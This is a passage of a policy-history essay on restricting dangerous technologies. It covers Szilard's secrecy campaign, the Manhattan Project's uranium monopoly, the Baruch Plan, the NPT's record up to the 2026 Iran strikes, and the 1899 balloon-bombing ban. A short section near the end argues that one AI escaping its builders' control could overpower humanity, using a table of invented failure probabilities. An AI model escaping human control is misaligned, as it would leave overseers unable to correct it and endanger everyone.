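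Szilard's colleagues had good reason to be sceptical. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian told Grace that the patent relied on a reaction nobody had observed, and that Szilard did not have fission in mind. A law based on Szilard's ideas in 1934 would therefore have regulated the wrong process.

That changed when chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938. In New York, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He considered a chain reaction unlikely and thought the cautious course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would work. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris about the danger of bombs, and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning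 his own fission research but not secrecy. No cable came for weeks. On 18 March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

Fermi had just agreed to hold back Columbia's papers on the same result, and now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission releases. He argued that if the others kept withholding their results, Joliot would have to join them, because otherwise they would see his results without sharing theirs. Within weeks, Szilard and his friends persuaded much of the field. Leading British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to stop publishing, and Niels Bohr, despite his doubts, agreed on behalf of his institute in Copenhagen. Physicists would still send papers to the journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals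 would delay printing them.

Joliot refused because he believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as he knew, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, he might lose the funding he needed to develop nuclear power. He also expected papers that circulated privately in four countries to reach Germany anyway. On 22 April his team published an estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission, which was high enough for a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission.

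Katja Grace studied the campaign in *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists her conclusions, including that Joliot's publication caused several powers to start weapons programmes. This probably overstates the publication's effect. Ord points out that once Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer knew of fission, they each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another. An American news service had also reported in February that an explosive chain reaction was possible. Joliot's silence might have gained months, but hardly years.

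Even the experts did not yet know how serious the danger was. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot, published an estimate that a bomb would need 44 tons of uranium, or 13 with a casing that reflected neutrons. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, calculated that "a pound or two" of nearly pure uranium-235 would be enough. Their figure was too low, but much closer to the true amount. If a government had asked experts in 1939 whether to restrict uranium, they would probably have said that no aircraft could carry the bomb.

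Szilard had more success in 1940. He persuaded Fermi not to publish the finding that graphite works as a moderator, and Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that pointed towards plutonium. The Germans had measured graphite wrongly and never discovered the mistake, so they relied on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Soviet physicists published a correct measurement in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed it, so Fermi's silence may not be why they never corrected their mistake.

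### Buying up the world's uranium

In June 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium, which a reactor can also turn into fissile material. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, chaired the Trust. The Nuclear Museum says that the two governments wanted to deny ore to other countries, including the Soviet Union, then their ally. To hide the spending from Congress, officials moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account. The Trust's most important target was the Belgian Congo, which supplied 68 percent of the Manhattan Project's uranium, according to the online history *Manhattan Project feed materials program*. In 1945 the Belgian government granted the Trust exclusive rights.

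Groves predicted in September 1944 that the Trust would control 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war. In a letter of 3 December 1945 to Robert Patterson, who chaired the joint policy committee, he claimed that the Trust controlled 97 percent of the output of the countries then producing uranium. The Trust also claimed 65 percent of the world's thorium.

These figures may well have been right, but market share was the wrong measure, because a bomb programme needs a certain number of tonnes, whatever share of world output that is. The 500 tonnes in the American plutonium programme were only about 6 percent of what the Manhattan Project had acquired by the end of 1946. Groves's 97 percent also left out countries that had not begun mining, and he himself mentioned large low-grade deposits in Sweden in his letter. Ore made up so little of the cost of a bomb that a determined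 government could afford to mine poor deposits. As Ord concludes, uranium is too common in low-grade ore for anyone to monopolise it for long.

Groves nevertheless became confident that the monopoly would last. From November 1945 he usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). He thought the Soviets' poor ore would require a "revolution in extraction techniques" that their engineers could not manage. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

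Groves's estimate prevailed largely because people assumed he knew the most. His efforts to corner the ore were an important reason for his confidence, but he treated them as a state secret, so few people could question his reasoning. Secrecy rules also kept Bush, Conant and Szilard from making their case. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute President Truman's belief in a long monopoly directly to Groves. They cite Carl Shulman's calculation that Soviet output in 1946 was about 14 times the cost of the Manhattan Project. A similar project spread over four years would have taken a little under 2 percent of Soviet output a year, a heavy but not impossible burden.

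The buying programme also gave Moscow evidence that its allies were working against it, because Soviet spies reported the programme in early 1945.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, is the closest real law to the one Russell imagined. It made the federal government the owner of all fissile material in the United States and of nearly every plant that could produce it, and put them under an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians. Transferring or exporting more than a trivial amount of uranium or thorium ore required a licence. The Act also restricted information about bomb design, the production of fissile material and its use for power. Disclosing such information with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty.

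The Federation of American Scientists recalls that, for the scientists who mobilised after the war, a question of prime importance was whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge. The civilians won, but Zaidi and Dafoe think the fight damaged the prospects of an international agreement because it used up the scientists' time and led conservatives to ally with the military on both issues.

No private American group built a bomb, but none is known to have tried, so this is little evidence that the law worked. Restricting bomb material to the government also does little to limit the danger from governments. The US government used its monopoly to build more bombs, and the world's stock grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, nearly all of them American.

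The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did not restrain other countries. It cut off even Britain, a partner in the Manhattan Project, from American atomic information. Most members of Congress did not know about the secret wartime agreements under which Britain expected to keep receiving it. In January 1947 British ministers decided to build their own bomb, which was tested in October 1952. They might have built one even without the American law, since they wanted a deterrent that did not depend on the United States.

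### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan

A State Department plan of March 1946 was an attempt to answer Veloso's question about the whole world, which an American law could not do. Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power company, oversaw the work, and Oppenheimer led the consultants who wrote it. They believed that inspection alone would fail, so they proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own every uranium mine and every plant capable of producing bomb material. This would have made verification simpler, because a secret national mine would itself have broken the rules, and inspectors who found one would not have had to prove what it was for.

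The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would gain a large advantage if the system collapsed. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the plan relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Countries were to run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants thought would be very hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists soon pointed out that this idea was impractical.

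Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch rewrote the plan, partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan.

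| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | Owned by the international authority | Run mainly by private firms, under licence or inspection | No international ownership |
| American bombs | Given up in the last stage | Given up in the last stage | Destroyed within three months |
| Early steps | Gradual exchange of information | Survey of Soviet uranium and other resources | Ban on making or using bombs |
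| Penalties | Few details | Swift punishment, with no veto in the Security Council | Set by each country's own law, with the veto kept |

The Soviet government objected mainly to the order of the steps. *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs while the system was being set up. The survey would have shown Washington where to aim a preventive attack, and the Americans could still have abandoned the plan afterwards. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made much the same criticism. He said that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to commit itself. Soviet advisers also expected any international authority to be American in practice. Hatz reports that a later study by Boudreaux and colleagues attributes the refusal to Moscow's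 view of the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

Baruch cared most about abolishing the veto, but as Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out, the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the arrangement would collapse whether or not that power had a veto, and the only serious penalty left would be war.

In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. That ended any real chance of agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would not have saved it. Stalin had fully committed to building a bomb after Hiroshima and did not want foreign inspectors. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb project. There is less evidence from the Soviet side than from the American, but most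 of it supports the same conclusion. Baruch's changes probably made it easier for Stalin to refuse, but probably did not cause him to.

American leaders did not want an agreement badly enough either. Many expected to keep their monopoly for years, so they thought they would lose little if negotiations failed. Groves's uranium purchases made a treaty harder to reach by strengthening the belief that the United States could do without one. Whatever the wording of a treaty, any inspections thorough enough to reassure American leaders would also have looked to Soviet leaders like preparation for an attack.

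Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Governments later turned to narrower measures, including a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Where the Soviet bomb came from

The Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. Bush and Conant's estimate had been very nearly right, and Groves's was about sixteen years too long. The test surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners.

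Uranium had been a bottleneck for the Soviet programme, which had only a couple of tonnes in 1943. In 1945 Soviet search teams found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in defeated Germany, and Igor Kurchatov, the head of the programme, estimated that this brought forward its first plutonium reactor by about a year. More came from mines in Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Bulgaria and Soviet Central Asia. The Czech mines had produced only 15 to 20 tons of uranium oxide a year before the war, but the new managers used prisoners and paid little attention to cost. The Trust's 97 percent had not covered ore that the Soviet Union could mine this way in territory it controlled.

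The design of the first Soviet bomb was largely American. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official, gave the Soviets a summary of Britain's secret study of the bomb. In 1943 Soviet spies reported that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs. In 1945 he gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet engineers copied the design.

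According to Ord, historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Without either the stolen designs or the German uranium, the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb by about 1952, assuming the two delays added up, whereas Groves's forecast implied a test in 1965.

### Whether secrecy helped

The three main studies disagree about secrecy partly because they examine different secrets. Grace looks mostly at physics papers before the Manhattan Project. She concludes that Szilard's secrecy campaign probably slowed the German programme in expectation, but may have made little difference because the programme fell far behind for other reasons. Wellerstein thinks the campaign's most lasting effect was to create the first system for screening physics papers on security grounds, which later became part of wartime secrecy.

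Ord gives Szilard more credit for holding back the work on graphite and plutonium but is more pessimistic about keeping engineering secret. Even from Los Alamos, key ideas reached the Soviet Union within roughly two months to two years. Ord infers that AI developers cannot leave safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, since rivals would be close behind. The comparison depends on rivals spying as well as the Soviet Union did, and Ord accepts that the Soviet success was unusual.

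Zaidi and Dafoe examine how secrecy affected the governments that relied on it. In January 1946, American planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that required 196 bombs, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year. Groves's forecast is a more serious case because it affected whether the president thought an agreement was worth having. It is the strongest evidence against secrecy in any of the three studies, since the mistake lasted for years and outsiders could have corrected it.

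In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb. Sources disagree about how much it helped the Soviet programme, which printed 30,000 copies in translation. Zaidi and Dafoe call it especially helpful, but Ord thinks it added little because spies had already supplied most of the information. Both can be partly right, since thousands could read the report although only a few Soviet scientists saw the stolen papers.

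### What an earlier or wider restriction could have changed

Before 1939 nobody had a good reason to restrict uranium, and the war began only eight months after news of fission reached America. A foreign law could not have cut Germany off from uranium, because Germany had annexed the Czech mines in 1938. An embargo on Belgian stocks would have been more useful. In 1940 German forces captured over a thousand tonnes of uranium compounds in Belgium. If the owners had shipped them abroad in time, Germany would have had less uranium and the Soviet Union might have found less in 1945, which might have delayed the Soviet bomb by up to a year. The outcome in Germany would probably have been the same, because a shortage of ore was less of a problem for its programme than the lack of scientists, political support and a correct measurement of graphite.

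A restriction would have mattered far more if it had also bound Britain and the United States, but fear of a German bomb made that almost impossible. Frisch later explained that he had not abandoned the idea of a bomb because Britain and Germany were at war and some German scientist had very probably had the same idea. Szilard, the leading advocate of secrecy, wanted to keep the knowledge from Germany but did not want to stop the research. In 1939 he worked with Albert Einstein to alert President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb.

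The Germans never came close to building an atomic bomb, and Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known they would fail. But Allied leaders did not know this when they committed to the Manhattan Project in 1942, and Ord is surprised by how little they spied on the German programme. Better intelligence might have made restraint seem less reckless. Without it, a law requiring restraint would have made them risk losing the war on a guess about Germany's progress.

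If they had held back anyway, the bombs that killed more than 200,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki would not have existed in 1945. The Soviet Union would have had no American design to steal and no proof that a bomb was possible. Ord considers that proof one of the most important secrets, because without it a government might spend a fortune and get nothing. The Soviet bomb could well have been delayed by more than the one or two years that spying is usually credited with saving. The delay would probably not have been permanent, since all five major powers in the war had started their own atomic research.

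After the war, only an agreement that included the Soviet Union could have kept the world free of atomic bombs. Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to approach Moscow before anyone used the weapon. Ord says that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, while Zaidi and Dafoe say that he mainly made Roosevelt suspicious of him. Zaidi and Dafoe's version fits the record better, because in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a note that rejected disclosure and called for inquiries into Bohr's activities. Ord adds that approaching Moscow would have had little downside, since Soviet spies already had access to the secrets. It is much less clear that it would have won Stalin over. Zaidi and Dafoe think that international control would have required something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945 or far less conflict over Europe and Asia.

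Russell's claim is more plausible for the bomb than for the car, because bomb-makers needed uranium and a shortage of it slowed the Soviet programme. Restrictions on uranium could have delayed the bomb by years. But a law would have had to bind both the United States and the Soviet Union to make today's world "drastically different", and in 1946 neither wanted a world without atomic bombs enough to accept the other's terms.

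## The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons

After the Baruch Plan failed, the main measure governments settled on was the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970. It came too late to stop the five countries that had already tested a bomb, but for nearly every other country it was early legislation. Its drafters also avoided half of Collingridge's dilemma because, unlike anyone writing a law on engines in 1896 or uranium in 1939, they knew after Hiroshima what harm they were trying to prevent. The remaining questions are who obeyed the treaty and whether they would have behaved differently without it.

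### The bargain

UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, from the United Nations disarmament office, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Those states are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises to accept inspections and not to make or acquire a nuclear device. In return, it keeps the right to civil nuclear power, and members that have the technology promise to share it. The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to help anyone else get a bomb, and all members undertake to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament.

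This bargain binds countries without nuclear weapons more firmly than it binds the five recognized nuclear powers. Countries without the weapons have a definite duty not to acquire them, and inspectors can check that they comply. The five must negotiate disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline for giving up any weapons and does not require them to admit inspectors. Each of the five can also block any amendment.

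The ban covers "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons, because a device meant for digging a canal could also destroy a city. In 1968 many engineers expected such civil explosions to be useful, and the treaty obliges the nuclear states to offer their benefits cheaply to other states. No market for them developed. The ban has held up much better than the engineers' forecast because it depends on what a device can do, not on its owner's stated purpose.

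Any member can leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The members first agreed to it for 25 years and made it permanent in 1995.

### Inspections, suppliers and penalties

Each treaty member without nuclear weapons signs an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and declares its nuclear material. Inspectors compare the declared amounts with what they can count and weigh, and seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits. The IAEA measures material in kilograms, which avoids the mistake Groves made with market shares. Its benchmark is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount a country would need for a first bomb.

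According to *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, a paper on nuclear inspections, such an agreement can be viable if inspectors can detect a serious violation in time and other countries respond. The NPT provides for timely detection, but its text contains no penalties. If the IAEA's board finds a breach, it reports the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members, which are also the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, vetoes them. Baruch had insisted that no country be able to veto punishment, but the 1968 treaty does not include that rule.

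The treaty also bars members from supplying fissile material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA can inspect the material. This rule was weak at first because a buyer could accept inspections of its imports and keep the rest of its programme closed. In 1974 India, which had not signed the treaty, tested a device that it had made in ostensibly peaceful facilities. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on lists of sensitive goods and conditions of sale. In 1992 the group made inspection of a buyer's whole nuclear programme a general condition of sale, though it exempted India in 2008.

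### Forecasts from the 1960s

On 21 March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four (Gard 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). His figure for 1975 was 15 or 20, according to the news summary on Realtime1960s. Today there are nine, the original five plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the annual assessment by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

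Supporters of the treaty often credit it with the difference, but Kennedy was describing what might happen without an agreement to end nuclear tests. That August, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial test ban. Kennedy also relied on a secret memorandum from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that was mostly about what countries were able to do. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) reproduces McNamara's estimates and lists the eight countries he thought might have the bomb by 1973.

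| Country | Years to a first test | Motivation, in McNamara's view | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Built bombs but has never acknowledged them |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | Gave up its weapons research |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | No bomb |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | No bomb |
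| Australia | Unclear | Low | No bomb |
| South Africa | No estimate | No estimate | Built six bombs, then dismantled them |

Two of the eight had the bomb by the end of 1973, and four eventually built it. McNamara did not name Pakistan or North Korea. He also estimated that Canada was only one or two years from a test but had "very low" motivation, which shows that a country's technical ability is a poor guide to what its government wants.

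American intelligence agencies made better predictions in January 1966, two and a half years before the treaty opened for signature. They expected only India to start a weapons programme in the next several years, and thought Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa were the countries most likely to want one within a decade. All of these countries except Egypt eventually built a bomb. But in 1964 the agencies had wrongly concluded that Israel's leaders had probably not yet decided to build one, as Burr (2012) points out in *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's*.

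If the 1966 estimate is the baseline, the treaty could have prevented much less proliferation than if Kennedy's is. Neither estimate reliably shows what would have happened without the treaty. The 1966 estimate looked only ten years ahead, and the analysts who wrote it knew that the great powers were already negotiating. Many more countries could build a bomb now than in 1966, so sixty years of restraint still needs an explanation.

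### Whether the treaty caused the restraint

Statisticians have tried to measure the treaty's effect by comparing members with non-members. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports on 13 such studies. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

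The main difficulty in judging the treaty's effect is that governments choose whether to join. Suppose 90 of 100 countries don't want a bomb and sign, while the other ten want one and stay out, and five of them succeed. Half of the non-members then have the bomb and none of the members do, even though the treaty has changed nobody's behaviour. The real world looks rather like this, because almost every country outside the treaty today has nuclear weapons.

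Other members may have wanted a bomb but signed under pressure, and inspections then made cheating too risky. In some countries, one government signed and a later one, more interested in a bomb, inherited the commitment. Iran, which ratified under the Shah in 1970, may be an example. All these governments have reason to claim they never wanted a bomb, so researchers cannot rely on their statements to tell which ones did. Bomb programmes are also secret and few, so revising the date of one can change a study's result.

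Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most careful attempt in 2016, in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* They treated each country in each year as one observation and estimated how likely it was to have ratified, given its circumstances. They then matched observations that looked alike except that one country had joined and the other had not. The estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members. If those chances stayed the same for ten years, the chance of at least one attempt would be

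non-member: 1 − (1 − 0.0665)¹⁰ ≈ 50 percent
member: 1 − (1 − 0.0114)¹⁰ ≈ 11 percent

That would be a very large effect, but it cannot apply to every member. About 185 members have no nuclear weapons, and if each had a 50 percent chance of starting a weapons programme within a decade without the treaty, some 90 of them would have done so, which hardly anyone believes. The estimate can at most describe countries like those in the matched sample.

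CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far. It notes that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. But a government's private wish for a bomb could well be that large a factor, and governments hide such wishes well. The study makes it more likely that the treaty restrained some countries, but it doesn't establish how many.

### Alliances, cost and pressure

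Three of the four countries on McNamara's list that never built a bomb (West Germany, Japan and Australia) were under American protection. Kennedy's officials thought protection mattered so much that they proposed a shared Atlantic nuclear force to make West Germany less eager for its own, but the force was never created. SIPRI reports that in 2025, amid strained relations between Washington and its allies, Germany and other European states showed interest in nuclear-sharing arrangements with France and Britain. These states were already members of the treaty, so their restraint evidently depends on more than having signed it.

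Cost is a weaker explanation. A 1985 American intelligence assessment, which Lavoy summarises, found that governments in developing countries had less incentive to seek the bomb than analysts had once thought, and that the costs had risen. Yet Pakistan and North Korea both built one despite being poor. A high price probably discourages governments that are only mildly interested.

There is better direct evidence for pressure from the great powers. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, asked both the Soviet Union and China for nuclear arms, and both refused. In the 1970s the United States forced South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for their defence, to give up work that could have led to a bomb. Both could probably have built the weapon, and they held back more because of American threats than because of the treaty. American policy was inconsistent, though. Henry Kissinger secretly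 advised Japan not to ratify the treaty, so that China would remain unsure of Japanese intentions, and changed that advice only after India's nuclear test.

These explanations partly overlap with the treaty, because it is easier to press a government to keep a promise than to make one, and inspectors supply evidence that a rival's spies could not credibly supply. The 1985 assessment described the treaty and its supporting rules as a strong force, largely because the two superpowers led them together. *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) suggests that the treaty might also matter because a government is more likely to comply when it sees few others cheating, as Japan's repeated deliberations about a bomb illustrate. If so, each breach weakens restraint in other countries.

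### Holdouts and breaches

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so they broke no promise under it by building bombs. They show the limits of Veloso's "small group" that obeys. Holdouts can also undermine members' compliance. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had helped Pakistan acquire enrichment technology, ran a network that sold it to Iran, Libya and North Korea, all members when the dealings began.

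Iraq belonged to the treaty but hid a nuclear weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in the Gulf War of 1991. The inspectors checked the sites that Iraq declared, but much of the secret work took place elsewhere. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but countries can decline to sign it. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq turned out not to have, even though inspectors had reported finding no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

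North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that its declared plutonium did not match their samples. An agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. SIPRI estimates that it has assembled about 60 warheads. Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, argue that the treaty nonetheless "worked", because its inspectors exposed the violation and so made diplomacy and sanctions possible. They are right that neither the treaty nor the IAEA has the power to punish. But the exposure was valuable mainly because it made a delay possible, and North Korea still built the bomb. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has produced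 nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, but North Korea fits that record only because it withdrew before building a weapon.

Violators have been punished unevenly. *Enforcement* (2022), a chapter of *Signing Away the Bomb*, finds that the more non-proliferation agreements violators belong to, the less likely they are to face harsh measures. It argues that this is because other states treat membership as a sign of a government's preferences, and use it to judge whether punishment would work and how dangerous the violation is.

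Some officials have wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons by force since before the treaty existed. Kennedy's administration considered bombing China's nuclear plants, possibly with the Soviet Union, which rejected the idea. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers concluded that they would "prefer to have a Chinese test take place" rather than attack without provocation, and China tested a nuclear weapon a month later.

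### The war over Iran's programme and the treaty in 2026

In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions, and inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then gradually exceeded the limits. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its inspection duties. Israel, a nuclear-armed state that has never joined the NPT, attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. No provision of the NPT authorises such an attack, and its preamble repeats the UN Charter's rule against using force.

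The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. They also cost the inspectors their knowledge of where the uranium was. The IAEA's last estimate of the stock, reported in EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), is 440.9 kilograms and dates from the day Israel attacked. Iran had enriched this uranium to as much as 60 percent, so by the agency's own yardstick it held enough for about

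440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10 bombs

if Iran enriched it further. The United States and Israel began a second campaign on 28 February 2026, a date given in Sputnik's *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026). In June Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and the IAEA's head said that inspections would go ahead, as Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported. But Murphy wrote on 19 November that inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites and had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the previous quarter. Meanwhile Iran has raised the prospect of enriching to 90 percent, according to Stephen N R, in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*.

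Force has so far kept Iran from building a bomb, or at least nobody has shown that it has one. But it has also given other governments a reason to doubt the treaty's bargain, because Iran stayed in the treaty and was bombed, while North Korea left and now has a nuclear arsenal that deters attack. SIPRI's director reports that influential people, including some world leaders, now recommend nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack.

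The nuclear powers have been doing less to keep their side of the bargain. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. SIPRI estimates that there are 12,187 warheads worldwide and expects the long decline in that number to reverse. China has about 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, and France has announced an increase in its own.

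The members' review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as the previous two had. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that American delegates insisted on a passage faulting Iran. Iran rejected the passage and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear-weapon states for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament. The failure did not change any member's legal duties. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, found that governments still strongly support the treaty in words but do too little to carry it out.

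### A few bombs and one uncontrolled AI

The treaty has been valuable even with partial compliance. Together with alliances and pressure, it has probably kept several countries from building bombs, and its inspectors have often given years of warning about others. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A tenth nuclear state would increase the danger, but a bomb does nothing until someone decides to use it, and other governments can threaten to retaliate. The world can therefore tolerate a few holdouts, although they still make it less safe.

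Threatening to retaliate against the builders of an advanced AI would not restrain the system once it had escaped their control. One such escape, anywhere, could be enough for AI to overpower humans. How much a partial ban would help therefore depends on how likely each builder is to lose control. The table uses invented probabilities and assumes that the builders' failures are independent.

| Number of builders | Chance of at least one failure if each has a 1 percent chance | If each has a 20 percent chance |
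|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22 percent | 99.6 percent |
| 9 | 9 percent | 87 percent |
| 1 | 1 percent | 20 percent |

If each builder is fairly safe, cutting the number from 25 to 9 removes more than half the danger, much as it might with bombs. If each is reckless, the same cut barely reduces the danger, so a treaty has to stop almost everyone. That would be easier than it was with the bomb in one way, because a government that expected to lose control of an AI would have no reason to want it, whereas a bomb offers its owner protection or influence. But governments and companies disagree about the risk, and those that think it is small will be the most eager to build.

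The NPT's exemption for countries that already had nuclear weapons would also be hard to carry over to AI. In 1968 the great powers would not have agreed to the treaty without it, and the treaty mainly restrained countries that did not yet have the weapons. A treaty on advanced AI with a similar cut-off date would let the leading developers continue, although they are the most likely to build the first system that humans cannot control.

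## Bans adopted before a technology was in use

Governments have banned a few technologies while they were still prototypes or ideas, whereas they agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty 23 years after the first atomic bomb. They banned bombing from balloons in 1899, blinding lasers in 1995, and human cloning and embryo editing from about 1990. Since 2013 campaigners, including Stuart Russell, have sought a similar ban on weapons that select their own targets. These early efforts are the closest precedents for a law against advanced AI, and their results have differed widely.

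### Bombs from balloons

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, Russia proposed a ban on dropping explosives from balloons "or by any similar means". The full conference accepted a version of it without debate, because the delegates were giving up very little. Balloons of the time went wherever the wind took them. When Austria tried to bomb Venice with balloons in 1849, some drifted back over the Austrian lines. Royse (1928), in *Aerial Bombardment*, found no record of anyone testing the idea in the 45 years before the conference.

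Better aircraft were already being developed. French engineers had flown a steerable airship in 1884, Count Zeppelin was building his first, and the US government had given Samuel Langley $50,000 to develop an aeroplane. A Dutch general, den Beer Poortugael, warned the conference that balloons could drop poison gas on troops. The American delegate, Captain William Crozier, wanted to limit the ban because he expected aircraft to improve. He accepted that balloons were too inaccurate to use and would kill bystanders for no military gain, but argued that a fully controllable airship might strike at the decisive point of a battle and so reduce suffering elsewhere. At his request, the ban was to last only five years. Foresight weakened the ban because some delegates expected to want the weapon later.

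All the great powers of Europe except Britain signed the declaration, according to the magazine Cabinet (2003). It applied only in wars between its parties, and stopped applying if a country outside the agreement joined the war. It expired on 4 September 1905, less than two years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight. Nobody had broken it by then, though no available aircraft would have made doing so worthwhile.

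By the second Hague conference, in 1907, several countries had changed sides. France now led the world in military aviation and opposed renewing the ban, while Britain, which had hardly any military aircraft and feared attack from the air, supported it. *The Peace Convention*, a newspaper report from that August, counted 30 countries in favour, five against and nine abstaining. Germany was among the 30, on condition that everyone agreed. A new declaration, meant to last until the close of a third peace conference, was adopted by 27 of the 44 countries. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not join it. Of the great powers, only Britain and the United States ratified it, according to *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons*.

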